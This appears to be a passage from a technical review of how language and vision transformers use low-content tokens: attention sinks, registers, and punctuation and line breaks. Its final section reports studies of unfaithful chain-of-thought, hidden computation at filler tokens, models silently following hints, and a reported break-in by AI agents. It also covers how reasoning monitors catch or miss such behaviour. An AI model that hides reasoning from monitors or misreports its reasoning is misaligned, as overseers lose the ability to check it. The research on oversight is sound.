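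Sinks can also form at later tokens, which, unlike the first token, can attend to everything before them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang et al., 2025) describes sinks that form only in the middle layers. In a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a reasoning text looked ordinary up to layer 22, where the feed-forward network turned their vectors towards that of the first token. The stronger the network's output, the longer the sink lasted, from 2 layers to 22.

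These secondary sinks usually occur at tokens with little meaning. They appear around the depth where the first token's sink is weakest, so Wong and colleagues suggest they may compensate for that weakness. The Qwen families in the study had secondary sinks, but others, including Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, did not. The sinks were more common in Qwen2 models with extra training on maths. Their effect on the text models write is unknown.

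A secondary sink could retain some information about the prompt. Wong and colleagues count a token as a sink if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's, where 1 means the same direction. A vector with a similarity of 0.95 can still have a component in other directions that is 31% as long as the whole vector. Which tokens become sinks also depends on the text, so even a sink with constant content could carry information to later positions. Nobody seems to have tested whether models use either kind of information. That would require swapping the sinks' keys and values between prompts.

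### Models without sinks

Sinks are inconvenient for developers mainly because they often come with massive activations, and these outliers make it harder to store a model's numbers with fewer bits. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can represent (about 65,500) and became infinite.

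Removing the attention sink from a trained softmax model severely damages it, but a model trained from the start with another way to switch heads off can perform just as well without a sink. Gu and colleagues tested several alternatives in their 60-million-parameter models. One gives each head an extra learned key that belongs to no token. Another replaces softmax with the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without comparing it with the other scores.

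| Attention in each head | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax, extra key with zero value | 0.00% | 73.34% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights scaled to add up to one | 30.24% | – | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights not scaled | 0.44% | – | 3.70 |

The extra key completely replaced the first token as the sink, although it contributed nothing to the output. When Gu and colleagues gave it a large fixed value instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token. The two rows for sigmoid attention suggest that sinks are caused by the requirement that attention weights add up to one. At one billion parameters, unscaled sigmoid attention still had almost no sinks, but its loss was slightly worse than softmax's (3.10 compared with 3.07).

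Another option is to keep softmax and add a term to the denominator:

$$a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{i\le t}\exp(s_{ti})}$$

Here $s_{tj}$ is the score that position *t* gives to position *j*. The weights now add up to less than one, and the remainder isn't assigned to any token. With *b* = 8 and five tokens that each score 0, the weights add up to only 0.0017.

Xiao and colleagues tried this with *b* fixed at 0 in one of their small models. The model still depended on its first tokens, and its perplexity rose to 29,214 when those tokens left the cache. With a fixed *b*, a head can switch off only by pushing all its scores far below zero, which may be hard to learn.

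OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models let each head learn its own *b*. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one model with 36 layers and 117 billion parameters and another with 24 layers and 21 billion, so the method works at a much larger scale than in these experiments. But the method may not eliminate first-token sinks, since Yang and Song found that a small change to a gpt-oss model's internal vectors made its later layers attend more strongly to the first position.

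Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed comparison at scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position's vector. A gate near zero suppresses the head's output regardless of which tokens the head attends to. With the gates, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

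They tested gates in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token:

| Model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | – | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| Ordinary attention, larger feed-forward part | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84 | 52.54 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| One gate per number in the output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |

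Adding a single gate per head improved the results more than adding 400 million parameters elsewhere. Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. On a test of texts longer than those seen in training, gated models scored over 10 points higher.

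Only part of this improvement comes from removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues also tried adding the gate's output to the head's output instead of multiplying the two. That version can't switch a head off by setting its gate to zero, but it still lowered perplexity to 5.821, achieving more than three quarters of the full gain. They attribute part of the benefit to the gate making the head's computation non-linear, which would help even if the model had no sinks.

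The long-text result suggests that models don't need sinks to handle long contexts. Gated models may still need to limit mixing, but they can do this by closing their gates.

Other changes reduce sinks and bring some benefit. Li and colleagues normalised each head's output separately, which suppressed the first-token sink and made training converge faster. Shi, Wang and colleagues only weakened the sink in a finetuned Qwen3-4B, without further training, and the model's scores on five tests rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

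Sinks also occur in diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Rulli and colleagues found in 2025 that blocking attention to the sinks reduced these models' performance only slightly, so a model can develop sinks without depending on them as heavily as Llama-2 does.

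## Register tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer's tokens are small square patches of an image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Most of these models also have a class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and comes to represent the whole image. The models have no causal mask, so any token can gather information from the whole image, even one that starts out the same for every image.

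### Background patches with very large vectors

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) starts from a puzzle about DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from unlabelled images. DINOv2 did well on other tasks but poorly with LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch vectors, even though its predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST. Maps of where DINOv2's class token attends also showed bright spots in plain background areas.

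The spots were patches whose output vectors were about ten times as long as usual. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors have a norm (length) between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceed 150, or about six patches in a 256-patch image. These outliers begin to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They appear only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Outliers tend to occur where a patch looks very similar to its neighbours. In a photo of an aeroplane, one square of blue sky is much like the next, so the model loses little information by overwriting one of them. A patch of sky has some content of its own, because its pixels differ from image to image, but it adds almost nothing to what the surrounding patches show.

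Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what the outliers contain. The probes correctly predicted a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch's vector, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier's. The model adds a position signal to every patch before the first layer, so later layers must have removed much of it from the outliers. Probes also reconstructed an outlier's pixels less accurately.

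Outliers did much better when the probe had to classify the whole image from a single token:

| Token given to the probe | ImageNet (everyday objects) | Aircraft models | Car models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Outlier patch | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% | 18.6% |

A patch that probably showed only background was thus enough to identify the model of aircraft 79% of the time. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the transformer learns to recognise redundant patches and uses them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. Training doesn't require this, so it is the clearest case of a model repurposing low-content positions by itself, whereas with filler dots someone has to add the extra positions.

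*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments and found a wider gap on ImageNet with the largest DINOv2 model, 68.3% for outliers and 50.0% for ordinary patches. Outliers also scored about ten points higher than ordinary patches in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so small models can develop them too.

The pattern depends on the architecture. In PVT, a model that reduces the resolution in stages, a probe could read the position of high-norm tokens perfectly, and these tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classification. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found bright spots in the attention maps of a mid-sized DINOv2 model at patches without unusually high norms, so bright spots and high norms don't always occur together.

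### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues propose giving the model spare tokens so that it doesn't have to overwrite patches. These register tokens start as learned vectors that are the same for every image, and the model discards them at the output. The idea resembles Burtsev and colleagues' memory tokens for translation.

Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without registers, normally adding four registers per model. With registers, no patch token had an unusually high norm (vector length), and in DINOv2 only the registers had very high norms. The table shows scores without and with registers. Segmentation means labelling every pixel, and the object discovery score is the percentage of images in which LOST locates an object correctly.

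| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (lower is better) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Registers made little difference to classification, helped somewhat with segmentation and depth, and greatly improved object discovery in two of the three models. DINOv2 with registers still scored below the original DINO's 61.9 on the same object discovery test.

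Registers probably didn't improve object discovery with OpenCLIP because LOST used this model's value vectors from attention, where the outliers didn't appear even without registers. OpenCLIP's outliers therefore seem to attract attention without adding much that is unusual to a head's output, much like the attention sinks that switch heads off in language models.

A single register was enough to remove the visible spots and gave most of the benefit on segmentation and depth estimation, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving as more were added. Four registers add less than 2% to the model's computation.

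The register also stored the kind of information that the outliers had held. On the aircraft test, a probe on a DINOv2 model without registers scored 73.3% using an outlier and 15.5% using an ordinary patch. In a model with one register, a probe on the register scored 71.1%.

Registers added after training may not take over this role. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose developers added registers to an existing version and continued training. Early on, the outliers were still on the same patches and the registers had barely changed. The developers then copied the position signals of those patches into the registers and gave the patches averaged signals. After this change, the attention maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers.

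*DINOv3* (2025) reports that outliers appeared again when Meta scaled up to seven billion parameters, and that four registers removed them. In a shortened training run, registers changed ImageNet accuracy from 86.4% to 86.6% and the segmentation score from 53.2 to 53.0. Meta also tried a learned key and value that belong to no token, which left some outliers in place, and chose registers for the final model. Registers did not prevent another kind of outlier, in which a few entries become very large in the vectors of all patches.

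Registers can have a negligible effect on benchmark scores in smaller models too. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a large DINOv2 model scores 85.3% on ImageNet both with and without registers, and 45.6 and 45.7 on segmentation.

A cleaner attention map doesn't necessarily explain the model's output better. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token may read mainly from the registers. A map that shows only the class token's attention to patches would then leave out most of what determines the output.

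### The neurons behind the outliers

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the outliers to a few neurons in the feed-forward networks. In an OpenCLIP model, outliers appear at layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the outlier patches. In a 24-layer DINOv2 model, they appear around layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons behave this way.

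To test whether these "register neurons" cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues took each neuron's highest activation in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Giving random neurons the same high activations didn't have this effect.

Moving an outlier onto a patch also removes that patch's content from the rest of the computation. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of a different object on it. In a test with about 1,000 such images, the writing caused a misclassification 50.5% of the time. After Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the writing, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image itself (7.6%). This result is stronger evidence than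 the probe results that outliers lose their local detail, because it shows the effect on the model's output.

The same technique can add a register to a finished model without any training. Jiang and colleagues appended a token consisting of zeros and moved the outliers' activations there. They compared this with the publicly released version of DINOv2 that has four trained registers:

| Test | No registers | Four trained registers | One untrained register |
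|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Object discovery (VOC 2007) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

The untrained register provides most of the gain in object discovery. It also gains information about the image, although it starts with none. A probe on the register scored 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on an outlier patch, while a probe on a patch in the centre of the image scored 73.3%.

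### Registers as attention sinks

Fesser and colleagues studied attention sinks in trained vision transformers and found that the class token receives the most attention in early layers, while patches receive the most in deeper layers. In the largest DINOv2 model, sinks in early and middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so heads can switch off by attending to them. Sinks in deeper layers have value vectors of normal length and broadcast information to other tokens.

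Fesser and colleagues confirmed the difference by changing the sinks' value vectors and measuring the effect on the final patch vectors. Setting the short value vectors to zero had little effect, but replacing them with ordinary ones was disruptive, as expected if these sinks switch heads off. Setting the broadcasting sinks' value vectors to zero changed the final patch vectors substantially.

In DINOv2 with registers, the registers become attention sinks and receive most of the attention that goes to sinks among the patches and the class token in the model without registers. Most of these register sinks have short value vectors, and a smaller group broadcasts information to other tokens.

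Gates that let a head directly switch itself off replace only one of these functions. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates, sinks with short value vectors fell from 0.25 to 0 per image, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. These counts come from one training run per version and depend on how strictly one defines a sink, but broadcasting sinks increased under every definition they tried.

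In a separate comparison with three runs per version, registers raised the score on one segmentation test from 0.438 to 0.499. One gate per head raised it to 0.476, and both together raised it to 0.524, so registers seem to provide something that gates do not.

### Whether the model uses what registers store

Registers can both hold information about the image and regulate attention, but the evidence that the model depends on the regulation is stronger. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons in OpenCLIP to zero, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a fixed key and value, averaged from a test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although the fixed vectors contained no information about the image being classified.

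Fesser and colleagues found a similar result for broadcasting sinks. Replacing a sink's value vector with one from another image changed the patch vectors much less than replacing it with an ordinary value vector, so most of what these sinks broadcast seems to be the same for every image. Sun and colleagues also concluded from their interventions that registers act as learned constants. In the model they studied, the massive activations all occurred in one of the four registers.

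Other studies suggest that registers do more than this. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found features in DINOv2 that are active only at registers and respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. This shows that registers contain this information, but not that the model needs it. The class token may already contain much of the same information, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding the registers to a classifier's input, alongside the class token and the average patch, changed its accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

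Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, replaced registers in a small DINOv2 model with average values. Replacing one of the four had almost no effect, but replacing a second reduced the similarity to the original output vectors by about 0.5. If the registers only supplied constants, averages should have worked about as well. However, Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in DINOv2 models of this size, so the small model's registers may work differently from those in larger models.

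The swaps between images gave a very different result from Brauer and colleagues' swaps of filler dots between questions, which moved DeepSeek V3 towards the other question's answer. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because Fesser and colleagues measured changes in patch vectors rather than in the model's answer. A closer equivalent would swap all the registers between photos of an aeroplane and a car and check whether the predicted label changes.

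## Punctuation and line breaks in ordinary text

Rows of dots appear mostly in experiments, but nearly every long answer from a language model contains commas, full stops and line breaks. These tokens also mean little by themselves, though they aren't strictly empty, because their placement depends on grammar and moving a comma can change what a sentence means. Still, a reader wouldn't expect a comma to contain the verdict of a film review, or a line break to contain the last word of the next line of a poem.

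A comma or full stop usually follows a complete phrase, so its position is the first that can attend to both the whole phrase and the mark that ends it. At the comma in "John hates parties," attention heads can collect information from all three words, and the feed-forward networks can combine it into a record that John dislikes parties. Later positions can read this record from one place in the KV cache instead of working it out again. The comma's vector also has little content of its own to preserve.

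The model also uses the vector to predict the next word, and the experiments on pause finetuning showed that this can compete with storing a summary. But many words could follow a full stop, so a rough prediction there may be nearly as good as a careful one, which would leave room in the vector for other information.

### Summaries at commas and full stops

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with short stories about two people, such as John, who loves parties, and Mark, who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model must complete "John feels very". The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

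Tigges and colleagues then replaced value vectors in Pythia-2.8b, an open model, with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing them at the whole phrase, including the commas, reduced the difference in scores by 75%. Replacing them only at the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and only at the commas by 37%. The commas therefore mattered about as much as the words they followed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't shift attention away from the altered commas, which means the figures don't show how well it could have compensated.

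The summaries mattered more when irrelevant text separated them from the final question. Replacing the values at the full stops had 29% as much effect as replacing those at the phrases before them when there was no irrelevant text, 63% with 10 irrelevant tokens, and 115% with 22. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts, but 22 tokens is a short distance.

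Real film reviews gave a similar result. The model represents sentiment mostly as a single direction in its vectors, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Tigges and colleagues removed this direction from the vectors for reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full drop. Removing random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

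The role of full stops varies between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, finetuned three models on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set vectors to zero in one layer at a time, either at the full stops and question mark or everywhere else. These punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

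The GPT-2 result partly reflects the format of the puzzles, which end in a question mark. If the model produces its answer at that position, the information has to be there in the last layers, whatever the token is. A vector of zeros is also unlike anything the model processed in training.

Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the inserted sentence rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect on Gemma. Some models therefore pass a sentence's content through its full stop, but only in certain layers.

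### Removing punctuation, or keeping little else

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the preceding text can be recovered from a single token. The researchers combined the token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. Across the OPT, Phi and Llama models they tested, the error was lowest for punctuation and determiners such as "the", and highest for nouns. As with probes, successful reconstruction doesn't show that the original model uses the information.

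They also deleted tokens from the questions in two benchmarks. On MMLU's exam questions, deleting all punctuation lowered the scores of four models by between 0.7 and 1.4 points. The losses were larger on BABILong, which scatters facts through long passages from books. The table shows percent accuracy on BABILong. Stop words are common words such as "the" and "and". For the last column, GPT-4o chose which stop words and punctuation marks to delete without changing the meaning.

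| Model | Original text | No punctuation | No punctuation or stop words | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models store context in these tokens. But deletion also makes the text harder to read and unlike the training data. For Mistral and Qwen, deleting the tokens GPT-4o chose did slightly more damage than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark, although it should have removed fewer tokens. We wouldn't expect that if the only problem were that the models had fewer places to store context.

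Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, left the text intact and restricted what the model could read from its cache. They had noticed that Llama-3-8B gives a lot of attention to separators, meaning punctuation marks, spaces and line breaks. Attention alone doesn't show that a token holds information, since sinks also receive a lot of it. So Chen and colleagues kept only the cache entries for the first three tokens, all separators and the most recent 256 tokens. They tested this on GSM8K, with eight worked examples and written reasoning:

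| Cache entries kept | Average share of cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8% |
| First three, separators, 256 most recent | 47% | 77.2% |
| First three, 380 most recent | 48% | 70.9% |
| First three, 256 most recent | 26% | 69.7% |

The second and third rows use about the same amount of cache, and keeping separators scored about six points higher than keeping the same number of additional recent tokens. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals also did clearly worse than keeping separators. But three other methods of choosing what to keep scored between 75.8% and 76.5% with about the same amount of cache, so separators aren't the only tokens that can substitute for the discarded ones.

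The maths test is weaker evidence about memory than the scores suggest. A typical GSM8K question and its solution fit into 256 tokens, so most of the discarded entries probably belonged to the worked examples, which matter much less than the question.

A better test of memory hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. When the cache kept separators, the model usually succeeded even after the entries for the sentence's words were gone. It couldn't do the task when the cache kept only the initial and recent tokens. At least one separator must therefore have preserved some of the sentence's content, though not necessarily the one that ended it.

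Chen and colleagues also trained models under the same restriction. Those models did well too, but their training forced them to store information at separators, so their results are weaker evidence about what ordinary models do.

### Planning at a line break

A line break can also help a model prepare what comes next. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that Anthropic researchers reported in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

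The Anthropic researchers used a second network to break the model's internal vectors into interpretable parts, called features. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The line changed well before its last word, which is consistent with the model writing towards a rhyme it has already chosen.

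*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives more details of the original experiment. The researchers suppressed both rhyme words and inserted a feature for "green" at one position at a time, which had an effect only at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

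Haiku's weights are private, so Maar and colleagues tried a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between the vectors for lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

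They also tested question answering, which is closer to everyday use. Some questions had answers such as "an eye" and others "a heart". Changing a vector at either the question mark or the token before it shifted the answer in all 23 models. It also changed how often the models wrote "a" or "an", so the upcoming noun was already affecting the words before it.

The last word of a line is not an empty token, and a model that can attend to it may not need the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions directly. They replaced the vectors at one position, in every layer, with those from a couplet whose first line ended differently, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the model's second line then took the other rhyme:

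| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Above that layer, replacing the last word's vector has much less effect, while replacing the line break's vector in layer 33 alone produces the other rhyme 63% of the time. These figures come from only five pairs of couplets, and the 95% interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is far too large to be chance.

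Probes alone would have been misleading. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes at the first word of the second line. The line-break vector therefore contained information about the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B too, but replacing that vector hardly affected their output. These models seem to attend to the last word of the first line when they generate the rhyme.

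Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, so size alone doesn't determine which models use it. Within one family, though, larger models seem to plan more in general. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model plans, for example, when it represents the word "accountant" in advance and so writes "an" before it. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

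Jacopin found no sign of a rhyme plan at the line break in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, inserting a feature for a rhyme word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. The intervention was strong, but its direct effect lasted only one token.

A second experiment on the same model used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced the line break's vector in every layer with the one from the other poem. The fourth line then took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the swap. The vectors at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result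 applies, not as a refutation.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break seems to have a simpler role than a row of dots in an arithmetic problem. Ma and Rui found that five attention heads transfer the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried between the two produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the whole vector in the best layer. Replacing the output of the feed-forward networks at the line break never produced the other rhyme. The line break therefore mainly receives rhyme information from the last word, whereas DeepSeek V3's dots contained numbers that the model had to calculate.

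## What this means for reading generated text as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text to learn how they reached the answer. Treating the text as a record can mean making any of three claims about it. The text is complete if it contains every step that mattered. It is causal if the model gave its answer because of what it had written. It is sufficient for monitoring if a reader would notice the model doing something wrong. Computation on empty tokens refutes the claim that the text is complete, only partly undermines the claim that it is causal, and weakens the claim that it is sufficient for monitoring on some tasks more than on others.

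### Steps missing from the text

DeepSeek V3's dots show that generated text can be an incomplete record of a model's computation. The model stored facts and calculated values at the dots and used them in its answer, but a transcript would show only a question, a row of dots and a number. Pythia-2.8b also kept information about a story's characters at ordinary commas. The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps can be missing between one written token and the next, but a model can still do a lot of computation within that limit.

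Pfau and colleagues explain that this matters for safety because the most common methods for making models behave as intended, such as training on human ratings of replies, evaluate only the output. These methods can't evaluate reasoning done at a row of dots, because the dots look the same whatever the model computes there.

Dots are the simplest filler, but Pfau and colleagues point out that lorem ipsum or a repetition of the question could serve the same purpose, as long as the text takes little computation to produce and comes before a harder token. A fluent explanation could also serve as filler if writing it left the model with spare capacity. Unlike dots, the explanation would mislead readers if it described one method while the model used another.

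OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example of reasoning text that has nothing to do with the answer. OpenAI asked the model which official was called the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else in its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. It may have already known the answer, so the example doesn't show that the model used the text as filler.

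### Whether the text caused the answer

Extra text can improve an answer even when its content makes no difference. Opus 4.5 gained about as much from lorem ipsum as from counting. So if a model does worse when someone deletes its reasoning, the deleted text may have helped regardless of its content.

Baherwani and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3-235B to solve two maths problems in one reply, to test whether its reasoning about the first could carry hidden work on the second. In one version, deleting the reasoning about the first problem lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the full score. The model never learned to hide work in that reasoning under any of the rewards they tried, which is some evidence that meaningful text doesn't easily become filler.

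Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested the role of content by training models on the wrong reasoning. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. For one model, they shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log for a different one. The models had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 examples each:

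| Text before the path in training | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Log for the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Log for a different maze | 83.3% | 0.0% |

On a more irregular type of maze, the model trained on shuffled logs scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct logs. Finetuning a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, gave largely similar results. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the logs help for reasons unrelated to what they mean to a reader.

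The shuffled logs come close to the meaningful-looking filler that Pfau and colleagues warned about. But accuracy alone doesn't show that the model works out the path while writing the log. The logs may also have improved training, as pauses seem to have done in Kim and colleagues' experiments. And since the model writes its own log for each new maze, the log could carry information that a validity check would miss.

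Training can also make generated text less faithful to the method it describes. Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model trained on correct logs for irregular mazes. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Large reasoning models seem to rely on their text more for hard questions than for easy ones. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b while the models were still reasoning. On MMLU questions that mostly test recall, the probes could identify the answer far earlier than a monitor reading the text. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, meaning that much of the text came after the model had settled on its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions,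 stopping early cut at most 30%.

Even so, some of the text reflected changes inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the expected answer.

Other decisions come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then altered the model's internal vectors to push it towards the opposite decision. This changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision instead of arguing against it.

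A model's written reasoning is most likely to have caused its answer when the model had to write down intermediate results to continue, as in a long calculation. When the model could have answered immediately, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer it had already computed.

### When the text is enough to catch trouble

A monitor, usually another AI model that reads the reasoning and flags problems, doesn't need a complete record. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that written reasoning leaves things out but argue that it is still valuable. They note that misbehaving models often state their intentions in it, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

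In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

Whether a monitor works is also separate from whether the text caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) presents two studies. In one, causal evidence linked the reasoning to the model's behaviour, but a monitor with full information about the task failed. In the other, a monitor succeeded although nobody had verified that the text reflected the model's actual reasoning.

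Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring can work. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though this habit could disappear with different training. On hard enough tasks, they must write it out, because a chain of steps too long for the model's layers has to pass through written tokens, and filler doesn't remove this limit.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. It guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, so the incriminating part could still be missing. It also applies to serious harm only if causing that harm takes a lot of reasoning. They think this is likely for plans that involve avoiding detection, but not for every dangerous action.

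In 2025, Emmons and colleagues tested the argument by giving Gemini models science questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. Some hints stated the answer, while others required a calculation that the models couldn't reliably do without writing it out. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on eleven models from six families.

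All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain, and they often didn't mention them. GPT-5.5 followed a simple hint without mentioning it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For hints that required calculation, this gap was only 5 points, and it was also small for most other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always said so.

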